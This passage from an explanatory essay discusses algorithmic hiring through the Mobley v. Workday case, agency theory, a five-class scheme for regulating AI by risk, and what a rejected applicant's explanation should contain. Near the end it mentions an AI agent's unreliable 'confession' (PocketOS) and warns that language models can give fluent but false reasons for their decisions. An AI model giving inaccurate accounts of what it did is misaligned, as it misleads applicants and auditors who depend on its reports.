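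Derek Mobley did not choose Workday's software or give it any instructions. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, use the term "algorithmic externalities" for harm to people who have no say in whether or how others use an algorithm. In their example, a police force relies on biased crime data, and the people it targets suffer most of the harm.

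The employers did the delegating in Mobley's case, but Krafft and colleagues extend agency theory to include someone in his position as an "external principal". He supplies data, the result affects him, and he has legitimate expectations about how the system should behave. He can expect the software not to reject him because of his race, though he cannot expect to get every job.

Mobley is a "principal" only in a loose sense. He cannot instruct or dismiss the software, and agency law does not entitle him to its loyalty. But he does face the problem of unequal information that economists describe.

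Krafft and colleagues do not expect him to solve that problem alone, so regulators and auditors would have to act for people like him. They should examine a system more closely the more harm its decisions could do, counting both the number of people affected and the harm to each. They should also look more closely the further the system could depart from those people's legitimate interests without anyone stopping it. That is more likely if people cannot switch to another system or judge the results for themselves, if the system behaves unpredictably, or if no human reviews its decisions.

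| Class | Example | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software that chooses clothes a customer can send back | Competition, with little or no special regulation |
| 1 | Software that places advertisements in a search engine | Basic disclosure, and outside tests that compare inputs with outputs |
| 2 | Software that selects job applicants | Checks on its objectives, training data and fairness |
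| 3 | Software that looks for breast cancer in scans | A full audit and traceable decisions, perhaps using only models that people can interpret |
| 4 | Weapons that may kill without human oversight | Possibly a ban |

The boundaries are not meant to be sharp, and regulators would still have to examine each case. The checks in class 2 rely on the fact that an auditor can sometimes confirm what a program optimises, whereas nobody can look inside a recruiter's head to confirm her aims.

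That works less well for modern AI. Dowding and Taylor give three reasons an algorithm may be opaque: its owner keeps it secret, most people lack the training to understand it, or it is too large and complex for anyone to follow. Disclosing the algorithm to an expert auditor deals with the first two but not the third. If an employer tells a language model to "find the best candidates", there may be no single measure of quality to inspect, and the auditor will have to rely more on testing what the model does.

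The matrix also works best for a system with one purpose. A general-purpose agent might both choose its user's shirts and screen job applicants. Regulators would have to classify each task rather than the software, and the employer would be responsible for applying the stricter checks when the agent screens applicants.

### What should an explanation contain?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful" information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Krafft and colleagues consider this too vague to show which kind of explanation suits which system. They also note that an organisation might avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by giving a human a marginal role.

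The purpose of an explanation suggests what should be in it. A rejected applicant may want to correct a mistake, challenge the standard the employer applied, or do better next time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software gives her 61 points and rejects anyone below 65. A message that her profile "was not a close enough match" would be true but useless to her. She needs to know:

- that software rejected her and no recruiter reviewed the decision
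- that it found a two-year gap in her employment and deducted eight points, without which she would have passed
- why the employer believes that such a gap matters for this job
- who can reconsider the decision, and by when she must ask.

If she was working during those two years and the software misread a date, she can have the record corrected. If she was ill, she can argue that the deduction is unfair to people with disabilities.

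Even a complete explanation of her own case would not tell her whether the software discriminates. Suppose it accepts 100 of 1,000 applicants under forty and 50 of 1,000 applicants over forty. Every rejected applicant could receive an accurate explanation without learning from it that older applicants were accepted half as often. She would need the results for each group, or an auditor who had seen them. Krafft and colleagues similarly warn that an explanation does not show whether the designers took enough care.

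The explanation must also describe what the software did. A language model can produce a fluent reason for any rejection, but that reason may be no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's confession. The employer can run the same application again without the gap, and if the score stays at 61, the gap was not the reason.

Employers have some reason to withhold details, because applicants who knew every rule could write their applications to suit the software. But telling one applicant about her own deduction reveals little that others could exploit. The employer will probably find it hardest to explain why it penalises the gap, since the software may have learned the pattern from past hiring without anyone deciding that it was a fair standard. Someone at the company must now decide whether it is fair, and if nobody there can defend the deduction, the employer should remove it and reconsider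 her application.
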